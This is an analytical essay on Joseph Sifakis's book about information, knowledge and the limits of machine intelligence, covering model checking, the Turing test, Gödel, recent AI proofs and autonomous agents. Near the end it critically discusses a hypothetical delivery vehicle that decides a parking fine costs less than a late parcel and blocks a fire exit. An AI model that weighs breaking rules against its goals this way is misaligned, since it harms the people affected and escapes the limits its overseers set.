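# Joseph Sifakis's "Understanding and Changing the World": Information, Knowledge and the Limits of Machine Intelligence

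## What is the book, and what does it mean by information and knowledge?

*Understanding and Changing the World: From Information to Knowledge and Intelligence* is a 158-page book by the Greek-French computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, published by Springer in May 2022. It discusses what knowledge is, how people and computers produce it, and what they can do with it. A Greek book of the same title came out in December 2020, according to the magazine LiFO. Sifakis wrote for a broad public. The publisher's description on Schweitzer Online places the book between sensationalist popular works and philosophical ones that non-experts cannot follow.

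Sifakis, who is from Heraklion in Crete, trained as an electrical engineer in Athens and went to Grenoble in 1970 to study physics. There he met his first computer and changed subject the same year, as he told Calude (2019), in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*. He opposed the Greek dictatorship, had a passport valid for three months, and spent four years in France without papers. In 1993 he founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, and in 2007 he shared the Turing Award, the highest distinction in computing, with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for their work on model checking. Model checking finds errors in hardware and software by building a model of every state the system can reach, then computing whether a required property holds throughout the model. Because it covers the whole model, it can establish that something never happens, which testing a number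 of cases cannot do.

By the mid-1990s Sifakis had concluded that nobody could build complex systems on verification alone, and he moved to designing whole systems. His wish for a general picture of the world was much older. In a July 2022 speech in Heraklion, *Αντιφώνηση* ("Reply"), he recalled that his father had once brought home Einstein's *The World As I See It*, and that the idea of forming his own worldview had stayed with him ever since.

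The book has three parts. Part I covers information, knowledge and the ways people develop and apply knowledge. In Part II, Sifakis compares computation with physical phenomena, and human intelligence with artificial intelligence. Part III is about consciousness and society, including the values that institutions help people share.

Sifakis opens with three questions. "Why?" is teleological and concerns purposes, and "What?" is ontological and concerns what there is. "How?" is gnoseological, a term more common in Greek and French than in English, and concerns how people obtain knowledge and how far they can rely on it. Part I is titled "For a Gnoseological View of the World". Sifakis probably chose this view because of the tools he uses. According to the publisher's description, he relies only on the theory of computing and on logic, and wants a treatment free of philosophical preconceptions.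 Those tools can establish whether a problem has an algorithm or whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not what the universe is for. It is more doubtful that anyone can begin with "how?" and avoid "what?", since Sifakis also defends the thesis that information is not merely a property of matter, which is an answer to "what?".

### Information and knowledge

Sifakis uses "information" to mean something abstract that symbols carry for whoever can interpret them, distinct from the physical thing that stores it. To illustrate, one can write the number four as "4", as "IV" or, in binary, as "100", and can store it in ink or as voltages in a chip. A reader who knows the notations gets the same number each time. But someone who reads "100" as a decimal gets a hundred from the same marks. The information therefore depends on both the marks and a convention for reading them.

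Sifakis's sense of "information" is far from what engineers and physicists usually mean by the word. The chapter *What is Information?* quotes Claude Shannon's 1948 question of whether one can define a quantity that measures how much information a process produces. His measure depends on how many messages were possible and how likely each was. A digit drawn at random from ten gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether it is a 4 or a 7. In Sifakis's sense, the 4 and the 7 are different information, and that difference is the reason to send one rather than the other. Both usages are legitimate. Surveys of the subject do not converge on one definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* notes, so an author has to choose a definition.

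The summary of *Understanding and Changing the World* describes knowledge as truthful and useful information that serves to understand or change the world. In the interview with Calude, Sifakis said that science aims to understand the world, engineering aims to change it, and computing contributes to both.

Sifakis's definition of knowledge changed over the years. In an earlier lecture in Barcelona, summarised by the city's supercomputing centre in BSC-CNS's *ACM Turing Laureate Lecture*, he defined knowledge as information that, placed in the right network of concepts, helps someone understand a subject or solve a problem. Under that definition, cooking was a domain of knowledge alongside physics, and the information did not have to be true. By *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), he was defining knowledge as "truthful" information, with the word in quotation marks, and warned that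 one cannot always establish truthfulness rigorously.

The traditional philosophical definition of knowledge is stricter. A person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. Sifakis keeps the truth requirement, drops the need for a believer, and makes justification a matter of degree. A manual on a shelf can therefore contain knowledge, and so can a trained neural network. In *Information, Thought, and Knowledge*, Colburn draws the line between information and knowledge in much the same place, arguing that having information requires none of the traditional criteria. For example, an out-of-date train timetable still contains information, but it is no longer knowledge because it is no longer accurate.

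Oddly, Sifakis's definition requires knowledge to be useful as well as true. The exact number of pebbles on a beach is a truth, but by this definition it is not knowledge if nobody has any use for it. It would become knowledge once an engineer needed gravel. The requirement is less strange if one thinks of the definition as an engineer's, meant to pick out what a person or a machine can act on.

### Kinds of knowledge and how far to trust them

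Sifakis treats truthfulness as a matter of degree. The book's third chapter covers the types of knowledge and their validity, and the 2018 paper ranks them with examples. Mathematics comes first, with theorems such as Pythagoras's that are true forever if one accepts Euclid's axioms. Scientific knowledge, such as Newton's laws, comes next. It generalises from experiments, so a new experiment can refute it. Empirical knowledge ranks below that, because it has no theory behind it and people keep it only because experience has shown that it works. Most everyday knowledge is empirical, and Sifakis puts the results of machine learning largely in this category too.

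A year later, talking to Calude, Sifakis changed these categories slightly. He now classed all knowledge of the physical world as empirical, from single facts (it is 30 degrees in Athens today) through generalisations to science, which was the part that models can explain. On this view, a law of physics differs from a rule of thumb less in the amount of evidence behind it than in having a model to reason from. He gave the example of a bridge, which people trust to stand because a theory supports the engineer's calculations. They would be right to trust it less if the only evidence were that earlier bridges had not fallen down.

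Technical knowledge fits the scale less well. The 2018 paper also distinguishes declarative knowledge, which states that some relation holds (energy is conserved), from procedural knowledge, which describes a transformation step by step. Algorithms, design techniques and cooking recipes are procedural. A recipe can work or fail, but it isn't true or false. The definition can still cover it if we treat the recipe as the claim "follow these steps and you will get bread", but then its place on the scale depends on whether someone came to believe that claim through theory or through trial and error. The classification in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) handles technical knowledge better because it sorts knowledge by validity, generality and mode of use instead of placing it all on one scale.

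Newton's laws are a harder case because, strictly speaking, they are false. They get the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and relativity has replaced them wherever speeds or masses are very large, but engineers still use them every day. If knowledge must be true, Newtonian mechanics is not knowledge, which few people would accept. The word has to mean something closer to "reliable within known limits", and Sifakis's later work fits that reading. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) includes a table of examples in which the evidence for Newton's theory of the solar system counts as conclusive, while a vaccine trial yields only statistical evidence.

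Even mathematics depends on people to check its proofs. A theorem may be eternal, but Sifakis pointed out to Calude that mathematicians had wrongly announced proofs of Fermat's theorem many times. A proof has to be readable so that others can check it, and everyone else is entitled to rely on it only once the mathematical community has accepted it. He compared the community's role to that of the authorities that certify aircraft software.

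### How people develop knowledge, and where the methods stop

The book's fourth chapter covers modelling in a language, levels of abstraction and modularity.

To model something is to replace it with a description that one can reason about. The language of the description affects how precise it is. For example, the 2018 paper includes this sentence about a lift: "The door is always closed when the cabin moves". The English leaves unclear whether the last centimetre of levelling at a floor counts as moving. In a formal language, the engineer has to decide. The requirement becomes a statement about two variables, speed and door, and a computer can check that the lift never reaches a state where the speed is not zero and the door is open.

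Something goes missing at each step, though. Sifakis's example is the longest time a program can take on a given machine, which matters a great deal if the program works the brakes. The real machine is too intricate to analyse whole, so the engineer builds a simpler model that errs on the side of caution. Analysing the model takes further approximation, again on the cautious side. The result is a chain:

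real worst case ≤ worst case in the model ≤ worst case as computed

The final figure is safe because the program will never take longer. On sophisticated hardware, however, it may be so far above the true figure that it has no practical use.

Sifakis explained in Barcelona that levels of abstraction help with scale. A physicist can work with the pressure of a gas and ignore the molecules, and a programmer can ignore the transistors. Modularity helps with complexity because one can divide a thing into components, study each, and combine the results.

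Combining parts into a whole is difficult because the whole can have emergent properties, which belong to none of its parts. Even thorough knowledge of every part may not be enough to predict them. In Sifakis's example, self-driving cars can each be safe and pursue their own destinations correctly, yet together still jam the road. He says it is an open question how far designers can translate requirements for the traffic into requirements for each car.

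Part of the difficulty is the number of possible states. If each of *n* components can be in *k* states, the whole system can be in as many as *kⁿ*. The first model-checking tools of Sifakis's group could handle about 20,000 states, but fifteen on-off switches already have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Sifakis prefers to avoid this problem by building systems that are correct by construction, using arrangements that engineers have already shown to guarantee some property. In a token ring, for example, the components pass a token around and only the one holding it may transmit, so two never transmit at once, however many there are. Engineers can rely on such a guarantee without proving it again, as they would with a theorem. There is no general theory for combining two of these arrangements so that both guarantees still hold, and the 2018 paper contains a call for one.

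### Physical phenomena and computation

Sifakis distinguishes physical processes from computations, even though computers can model much of the physical world. He compares the two in the book's fifth chapter and gives his reasons for the distinction in the Barcelona lecture.

One reason is that a description of a physical process, such as a stone falling, has to include time, while models of computation leave out physical time and resources. Long division is an ordered series of steps with no set duration, so it is the same procedure whether a clerk does it in a minute or a chip does it in a few billionths of a second. Time and resources both matter again when a program runs on a real machine, where it has to wait for memory and share a processor. That is why the worst-case time of a program is so hard to work out. The laws also differ in origin, since the same natural laws govern every stone,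 while a computing system follows the rules its designers impose on it.

Sifakis also concludes that because computing is discrete, it is limited in how fully it can capture continuous physical phenomena. If a stone is dropped from one metre, its height in metres after *t* seconds is 1 − 4.9*t*², which has a value at every instant until it lands. A program that uses this formula in steps of a hundredth of a second computes the height only at those steps. It puts the stone about 8 millimetres above the ground at 0.45 seconds and about 37 millimetres below it at 0.46 seconds, so it misses the moment of impact in between. Smaller steps narrow the gap between computed values but never close it.

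This is right about step-by-step simulation but less clearly right about computers in general, because a program can also handle the formula itself, a finite string of symbols that describes the entire fall, and solve it for the instant of impact. Sifakis's own research also suggests this. He studied hybrid systems, which combine discrete switching with continuous change, with Amir Pnueli and others, and he told Calude that most of the theoretical results on model checking carry over to them. However, many equations in physics have no neat solution, and a computer can only simulate those step by step. Physicists have not settled whether nature itself is continuous at the very smallest scales.

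Sifakis recognises physics, biology and computing as the three basic domains of knowledge. He treats mathematics separately because it provides models for all three. He includes biology because organisms mix physical and computational processes so thoroughly that no one can separate them. He said in the interview that biology would stop being a basic domain if someone managed to do so, but he does not expect that to happen.

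### Is information something over and above matter?

The argument so far has been about processes, but in the closing chapter, *Epilogue*, Sifakis makes the stronger claim that information itself is an essential facet of reality. The publisher's description places him in the "dualist tradition of logicians" and mentions his criticism of those who regard information and knowledge as merely emergent properties of physical phenomena. In the Heraklion speech, he named Plato and Leibniz among his lifelong points of reference. His dualism is not about souls, since the epilogue describes his view of consciousness as "mechanistic".

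The modest claim here is that information is not identical with whatever carries it, and the numerals "4", "IV" and binary "100" are enough to establish that. They don't support the more ambitious claim that information does not arise from physical processes at all. Ten euros can likewise be a banknote, a handful of coins or an entry in a bank's computer, and a convention makes each of them ten euros, but nobody infers from this that money comes from somewhere outside the world of people and banks.

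The best-known argument for the opposite view comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. In 1961 he argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum of heat, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Erasure takes a device that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one fixed state, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the heat released must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and experimenters confirmed it in 2012. Landauer concluded that information is always physical. On his view, every known bit is held in a device and every device obeys thermodynamics, so there is no reason to suppose that information is anything more.

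A dualist can accept all the physics. Landauer's limit depends on how many states a device has, not on what they represent. The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is the same whether the bit recorded that a lift door was open or that a patient was allergic to penicillin. Information can also need a physical carrier without being identical to it, just as a story needs at least one copy to survive but is not any of its copies.

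The physicalist can answer this well by including the reader. The ink of "100" alone doesn't determine whether it means four or a hundred, but the ink together with the reader's brain and schooling does, and a brain is as physical as ink. For most everyday information, this seems to me the better argument. It is weaker for mathematics. If the Pythagorean theorem is true forever, as Sifakis says, then it was true before there were brains, so no fact about readers can make it true. The physicalist will reply that people chose the axioms. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, and measuring heat won't resolve it. After Landauer's result, the ambitious claim is still tenable, but only for someone who already believes that mathematical truths exist independently of anyone thinking them.

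Logicians have an account of information that provides another test of Sifakis's view. Van Benthem and Martinez (2007), in *The Stories of Logic and Information*, call it information as range. To have information is to have narrowed down the ways the world might be. If someone rolls a die out of sight, there are six possibilities, and the news that the result is even cuts them to 2, 4 and 6. The account is attractive because it explains why the carrier does not matter, since the news rules out the same cases in Greek or in English, and it does so without positing a separate realm of information.

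The range account has an awkward consequence for mathematics. A theorem is true however the world might be, so learning it rules out nothing, and on this account a proof contains no information. Yet Sifakis puts mathematics at the top of his scale of knowledge. Model checking raises the same problem, because it derives what an engineer's model already implied. A defender of the range account can reply that a proof informs people about their concepts without ruling out any way the world might be, and this may be correct. But an engineer who discovers through model checking that a lift can move with its door open has learned something by any ordinary standard, without making a new observation. On this point, Sifakis's looser notion, which ties information to symbols and to what someone can get out of them, is more useful for studying computing.

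Krzanowski (2025), in *Information*, reviewed the modern theories of information and found questions about its nature still unresolved. Sifakis does not need to resolve them, because the comparison of human and machine intelligence in Part II requires only the modest claim that knowledge is separate from its carrier. If it is, a brain and a computer can hold the same piece of knowledge, and one can ask which of them can produce it and which can use it.

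## How does the book compare human and machine intelligence?

Sifakis compares people and machines by the kinds of knowledge each can handle. Chapter 6 begins with people and the distinction between fast and slow thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

### Fast and slow thinking

Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, as when people recognise a friend's face. Slow thinking is deliberate, and most people need it to multiply 23 by 17. They can explain afterwards how they got 391, for instance by adding 230 and 161, but nobody can explain in the same way how they recognised a face.

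In *AI: Today and Tomorrow*, a talk in Vienna in July 2023, Sifakis likened slow thinking to conventional programs and fast thinking to neural networks. A program carries out steps that a programmer wrote, so an engineer can read it and reason about it. A neural network consists of many simple units that each multiply their inputs by numerical weights, add the results and pass the sum through a fixed function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Sifakis said that networks learn to tell cats from dogs just as children do. A trained network contains data-based knowledge, which comes from examples and has no stated rules, while a program contains symbolic knowledge, which is stated in rules or formulas.

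The analogy works well for where the knowledge comes from, but less well as psychology. In *Machine thinking, fast and slow*, Bonnefon denies that machines think fast and slow in the human sense, although their makers may try to imitate both modes. In people, both modes belong to one mind, and tasks can move between them. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, but a year later can change gear while chatting. A payroll program doesn't become a neural network through practice, and it often runs faster than one, even though the analogy classes it as slow.

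In *AI: Where We Are, Where Are We Going?* (2023), a second Vienna talk that November, Sifakis added that neural networks do not execute algorithms. Taken literally, this is wrong, because multiplying and adding in a fixed order is an algorithm. But nobody can write out and check the method a network uses to tell cats from dogs, which is the important difference to an expert in verification.

Models that reason in written steps don't fit neatly into either half of the analogy. A language model produces text piece by piece, with one pass through the network for each piece. Asked for 23 × 17, it can write down 230 (23 × 10) and 161 (23 × 7), then use both to work out the total. Each pass resembles fast thinking and the whole chain resembles slow thinking, but the same network produces both. The written steps are still less useful to an engineer than a program would be, because a program's text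 determines what the machine does, while a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer.

In CERN's podcast *Fast and slow AI*, Kahneman said he found it difficult to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans would be essential. He did not think his distinction between fast and slow thinking set aside any part of intelligence for humans alone.

### Common sense and the snow-covered stop sign

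Sifakis believes that people have an advantage over machines in common-sense knowledge, the large model of everyday reality that they build through life and use to interpret what they see and hear. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) pointed out that nobody needs Newton's laws to expect apples to fall from trees. He thought it practically impossible to write all such knowledge down. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) wrote that arguably no AI system had ever had much general common sense, and that collecting more everyday facts would not produce one that did.

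In the 2023 paper on testing intelligence, Sifakis cites the book for the example of a stop sign partly covered by snow, which drivers still recognise. They see only a patch of red and a few angled edges on a post, but they can fill in the rest from their concept of a stop sign, which includes its colour, its size and how high it stands. Sifakis describes this as reasoning in two directions, up from the senses to the concept and down from the concept to what drivers should perceive. He argues that a neural network has no such concept and must be trained on stop signs in all weather conditions. If its weights suit only clean signs, white pixels in place of red ones change all the sums that follow, and the network may output the wrong label.

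One remedy is to give the machine the concept. *Using Knowledge Awareness to improve Safety of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a simulated car whose designers wrote down the colour and shape of each sign, what each sign requires, and the general rule that any sign means "slow down". When a partly visible sign appears at the horizon, the car can recognize that it is a sign but not which one. It therefore begins to slow, and follows the specific instruction only once the whole sign is in view. This lets it stop smoothly over four cells of the simulated road instead of braking hard in one. The car's behaviour is a small example of Sifakis's downward reasoning, but the designers had to write every fact by hand, which he thought impossible for common sense as a whole.

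Another remedy is broader training. In 2021, the year before Springer published the book, OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and their captions. It correctly classified about 76% of a standard set of photographs, matching an older type of network trained specifically on photographs of that kind. On sketches of the same sorts of object, the older network's accuracy fell to about 25% and CLIP's to about 60%. Sifakis's claim holds for narrowly trained networks but is too strong for networks in general. CLIP's results still partly support it, because accuracy fell 16 points even though the training images surely included plenty of sketches.

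The stop sign example also fits badly with the analogy between networks and fast thinking. Drivers recognise the sign instantly and without effort, which is fast thinking by Kahneman's criteria. Yet Sifakis explains their success by concepts, which he associates with symbolic knowledge. If fast human thinking uses concepts, they may also form inside a network without anyone writing them down.

Sifakis's view of how well machines handle language changed during 2023. In July he cited poor progress in analysing the meaning of natural language as evidence of how hard common sense is for machines. By November he credited generative AI with solving language problems that had never been solved, though he still classed it as weak AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks. He still complained about robustness, because a slight change to a question can change a network's answer.

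*MATH-Perturb*, a 2025 paper by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, supports this complaint. They made small changes to 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons in steps, fell by about 16 percentage points, and models often applied the old method anyway. People also do this when a familiar problem is changed slightly, and o1-mini is now an old model. Still, the result shows that written reasoning alone did not remove the weakness.

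Having a body may also matter. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) note in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* that people use their bodies to experience the world and build an internal model of it. For example, someone who has brushed snow off a windscreen knows something about snow that rarely appears in captions.

### Cognitive complexity and prediction without understanding

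The book gives machines the advantage on problems with a great many variables. People can grasp only a limited number of interrelated things at once, a limit Sifakis calls cognitive complexity. He observes that useful scientific theories involve a small number of independent concepts and parameters. The gas law *PV* = *nRT*, for example, relates four quantities (pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature) through one constant. When people study something like an economy, they simplify, and the simplifications may be unrealistic.

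Neural networks can find relations among far more variables than people can. Sifakis calls the resulting systems "neural oracles" because people can use them to predict complex phenomena with little understanding of why the predictions come true. He regards this as a new type of knowledge, between science and the implicit knowledge people gain from experience.

Weather forecasting is a good test because forecasters can use either method. In the scientific method, people observe the atmosphere, explain its behaviour by general laws of motion and heat, and write the laws as equations. A computer solves the equations, starting from today's weather, and forecasters compare the result with the weather that follows. If the forecast is wrong, they can ask which part of the model failed, perhaps its treatment of clouds.

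GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, also starts from observations, 39 years of global weather records, but it isn't given the physical laws. It receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Each state contains 227 quantities at each of about a million points, or about 235 million numbers. By feeding its predictions back in, GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In Google DeepMind's tests on years outside the training data, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

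Both methods begin with observation and end with testing, but GraphCast lacks the explanation in between. This matters most when conditions change. The laws of motion will still hold in a much warmer climate, and a forecaster can work out what they imply there. A pattern that a network found in past weather might not hold, and nobody can tell in advance by reading the network's weights. Sifakis gave Calude the similar example that someone who monitored every signal in his laptop could not work out which function it was computing.

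Calude asked Sifakis about magazine editor Chris Anderson's 2008 claim that big data would make the scientific method obsolete. Sifakis rejected it, and the way GraphCast was trained supports his view. Its training records came from a physics model that fills the gaps between measurements, so GraphCast depends on physical theory that isn't built into it. He is less convincing when he calls this type of knowledge new. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records of their cycles, without any theory of orbits, though such predictions can now be more accurate than those of a good theory, which is new.

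### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Sifakis objects that the result depends on the judge's opinion and on the choice of questions, since some favour abstract reasoning and others heavy calculation. He also thinks the test is too verbal. He wrote in 2018 that animals show intelligence without language and that much of human intelligence is not verbal either. His replacement test therefore allows any task with stated criteria for success.

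The 2023 paper contains a more surprising objection. Messages of limited length in a fixed alphabet are finite in number, so in principle a finite memory could hold every question with a suitable answer, and a machine that only looked up the answers would pass. The philosopher Ned Block made much the same point in 1981. The argument is logically sound, but no such machine could be built. With 30 symbols there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, messages of just 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a real machine that passes must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

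Sifakis says the objection does not apply to physical tasks such as driving, because their inputs vary continuously. This is doubtful, because a car's sensors turn the world into digital readings of limited precision. For a drive of fixed length, the possible inputs to the car's computer are therefore also finite.

A machine has since passed a version of the Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that after five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was the equal of a person, which suggests that Sifakis was right to find the test too narrow.

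Sifakis also relies on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. He concludes that no experiment can detect understanding from outside. But if that is right, a machine's mistakes about snowy signs cannot show that it lacks understanding.

### The argument from Gödel

In the earlier Barcelona lecture, Sifakis defined intelligence as the ability to formalise human knowledge and to create knowledge by applying rules of reasoning. According to BSC-CNS, he then said that computers cannot systematically discover induction hypotheses, and that this follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He argued that more data would not remove this limit.

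Induction here means a mathematical method of proving that something holds for every whole number. One proves it for the first number, then shows that if it holds for any number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. The induction hypothesis is the statement assumed for *n*, and finding the right one can take ingenuity. For example, to prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, one can assume that their sum is *n*². Adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, then gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Assuming only that the sum is some square *m*² is not enough, because *m*² + 2*n* + 1 need not be a square. Sifakis knew this difficulty from verifying programs, where a proof about a loop also needs the right hypothesis.

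*Lectures on Philosophy and Computation* states Gödel's result in terms of programs. No set of rules for proving that particular programs never halt can be both sound and complete. Sound rules never prove this of a program that does halt, and complete rules prove it of every program that never halts. If a set of rules were both, a computer could settle whether any program halts by running the program while searching for a proof that it never halts, since eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can settle this.

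If a computer could always find an induction hypothesis that works and complete the proof, it would have sound and complete rules, which is impossible. So no program can find the right hypothesis in every case.

This leaves open how often a program can succeed, and it does not show that people do any better. Mathematicians have no method that always works, and some problems have remained unsolved for centuries. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people escape this limit because they can see the truth of a statement that a given formal system cannot prove. But they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about the whole of their own reasoning. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't separate people from machines unless one already assumes that no computer could carry out human thought.

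### What the proofs of 2026 change

In 2019 Sifakis told Calude that neither neural networks nor conventional computing could approach human creativity. In the 2023 paper he wrote that machines were still far from matching people in abstraction and creativity, although he acknowledged that language models might lead to efficient solutions to symbolic reasoning problems. That July he said he did not believe that computers could surpass the intelligence of their creators.

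On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in "The Mathocalypse". The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

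In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai (November 2026) discussed in "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...". The conjecture is that any two corners of a polyhedron, even in many dimensions, are joined by a path of edges no longer than some fixed power of the number of faces. Disproving it requires showing that there are polyhedra whose shortest paths between some corners outgrow every such power.

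These results overturn the 2019 claim, at least for mathematics. Sifakis's 2023 statement was about machines at the time, so it may have been fair then, but it is no longer true of proving theorems. His doubt that computers could surpass their creators also needs an exception now, since experts had tried and failed to settle both questions.

The proofs also complicate his view that machine learning yields only empirical knowledge. Both passed a check by Lean, a conventional program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so people can rely on them without understanding the network that found them. On Sifakis's scale they are mathematical knowledge, the most secure kind, even though nobody can verify the workings of the machine that produced them. The two sides of his analogy complement each other here, since a neural network can propose an argument for a conventional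 program to check.

*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that symbols are ceasing to be the core mechanism of intelligent systems and becoming the interface between those systems and people. Lean proofs fit this only in part, because people need the symbols to check the machine's work, but the proof also establishes the theorem being communicated.

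The proofs of the two conjectures don't contradict Gödel's theorem, which rules out a method that always succeeds but not success in particular cases. Nor do they show that machines can choose their own questions, since people had posed both conjectures. They also provide no evidence about machines' awareness of the physical world. Sifakis remarked in 2018 that a chess-playing robot needs very little such awareness, because its surroundings are simple to interpret and the rules are clear. The same is true of a theorem prover, which receives an exact statement of its problem and doesn't have to interpret physical surroundings.

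## When does the book say machines should be trusted to act, and what risks does it see?

Sifakis's main example of an autonomous system is the self-driving car. Such a system consists of one or more agents that pursue changing goals in an unpredictable environment with little or no human direction. Unlike a theorem prover, which is given a fully stated problem, the car has to work out what is around it before it can decide anything. According to the publisher's summary, Sifakis treats autonomous systems as a step toward strong AI, which would have the breadth of human intelligence.

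He explains the step by comparing machines. In Vienna in November 2023, Sifakis described a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 22. Its designers fixed every response in advance, so he counts it as automated but not autonomous. A chess robot must choose between strategies, but the board stays still while it computes. A football robot must plan while the other players move. A self-driving car meets an unpredictable number of other road users, and its goals can conflict, as when arriving on time would mean driving too fast. In the 2023 paper on testing intelligence, Sifakis puts people at the far end of this series, because they can cope with any surroundings and keep changing their goals.

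AI has not advanced along the series in order. Language models now answer questions on almost any subject, while robotaxis carry passengers without a driver but can do nothing else. Breadth and autonomy have developed largely separately, so a very autonomous machine may be no closer to strong AI than a chatbot is. Sifakis has nonetheless become more committed to his view, and in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) he calls autonomous systems the "ultimate stage" of AI.

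### The five functions of an autonomous agent

The 2023 paper cites the book for five functions that together produce an agent's behaviour. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a ball rolls out from behind a van at the kerb 40 metres ahead.

Perception turns camera images and radar signals into usable information, such as a stationary van at 40 metres and a ball moving left. Reflection, as *Autonomics* (2019) defines it, uses that information to build and constantly update a model of the surroundings. The model can include what the sensors miss, such as the space behind the van where a child might be.

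Goal management selects the goals that matter now. In the 2026 paper, Sifakis separates goals an agent must respect at all times, such as avoiding collisions, from goals it can complete, such as reaching the station. When there is a ball in the road, the most important goal is being able to stop before the van, and arriving on time matters less.

Planning works out how to achieve the chosen goals. In 2018 Sifakis treated it as a kind of game in which the car controls its own speed and steering but not what anyone else does. A safe plan has to avoid every bad outcome whatever the others do, so the car must allow for a child running out. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it takes about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but only 9 from 30. If it brakes gently now, at 3 metres per second squared, it can slow to 30 within 21 metres,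 which leaves 19 metres before the van, enough to stop if a child runs out. Real software can look only a limited way ahead, because the possible futures multiply too fast to examine them all.

The fifth function is producing and using knowledge. A stored map may show a school round the corner, and earlier data may show that children often follow balls. After the drive, the system can record that vans tend to block this street in the morning. Sifakis called this function self-adaptation in 2018 because new knowledge can also lead an agent to change its goals.

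Separating the functions helps engineers see which parts they can trust. Given an accurate model of the street, they can prove that a plan avoids the van. But the perception is done by a neural network, which they can only test on examples. If it mistakes the ball for a plastic bag, even a perfect planner will plan for the wrong situation.

### Consciousness and the false tax return

Sifakis applies much the same scheme to people. In the book, he explains consciousness as an autonomous system that manages short- and long-term goals, using accumulated knowledge and criteria of value. This is the "mechanistic" view he mentions in the epilogue. The 2026 paper gives hunger as an example of a need inside an agent that creates a goal. A hungry person can order a meal, cook or go to a restaurant, and chooses based on factors such as their bank balance and the weather. If the same person is saving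 for a house, going to the restaurant meets the short-term goal but sets back the long-term one.

People choose between actions by weighing their gains and losses on several scales, including economic, legal and moral ones. Sifakis gives the example of a false tax return, which brings an economic gain but may lead to a legal penalty. Suppose the lie saves €2,000, the tax office detects one such lie in ten, and anyone it catches must repay the €2,000 and a €5,000 fine. The expected cost is a tenth of €7,000, or €700, so the liar gains €1,300 on average. The lie stops being profitable on average when the chance of detection reaches 2,000/7,000, or about 29%.

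Many people would still file an honest tax return because they would be ashamed to cheat. In Sifakis's scheme, shame counts as a loss on the moral scale, and people need some rate of exchange to compare it with euros. He says they accept one implicitly, based partly on common-sense knowledge.

The exchange rate can explain any choice after the fact, because whether or not someone cheats, a researcher can pick a weight for shame that fits. The scheme predicts something only if the researcher can estimate the rate from some choices and use it to forecast others. Some people also refuse to trade at all, and would not betray a friend for any amount of money.

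The 2026 paper partly deals with such refusals by distinguishing norms, which permit, require or prohibit actions, from value systems, which rank them. Yet Sifakis also writes that violating a norm can bring a gain as well as a sanction, and calls this a classic trade-off. This is a worrying way to design a machine, because a delivery vehicle might calculate that a parking fine costs less than a late parcel and block a fire exit every morning. Designers would have to decide which laws the machine may break when the gain outweighs the penalty.

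The account also leaves out what experience feels like. A car that detects a low battery and sets itself the goal of recharging does roughly what a hungry person does, but few people would conclude that it feels hungry. People also manage goals with little conscious attention, as when a driver gets home while thinking about something else. Sifakis usefully describes how an agent deliberates, but he does not explain why deliberation should come with any feeling.

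Leaving out feelings may matter even for decisions. Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry reject the view that experience is a by-product with no function, and propose that it has value in itself for the person who has it. If they are right, the feeling of shame is part of why the honest taxpayer cares about the moral scale at all. Sifakis could answer that nobody can test for feelings from outside. That is a good reason to leave them out of an engineering specification, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a theory of consciousness.

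### Institutions and shared values

Sifakis holds that individuals' values reflect those of their society. A society rewards actions that serve its common goals and penalises those that harm them. He gives institutions the role of maintaining the society's shared values.

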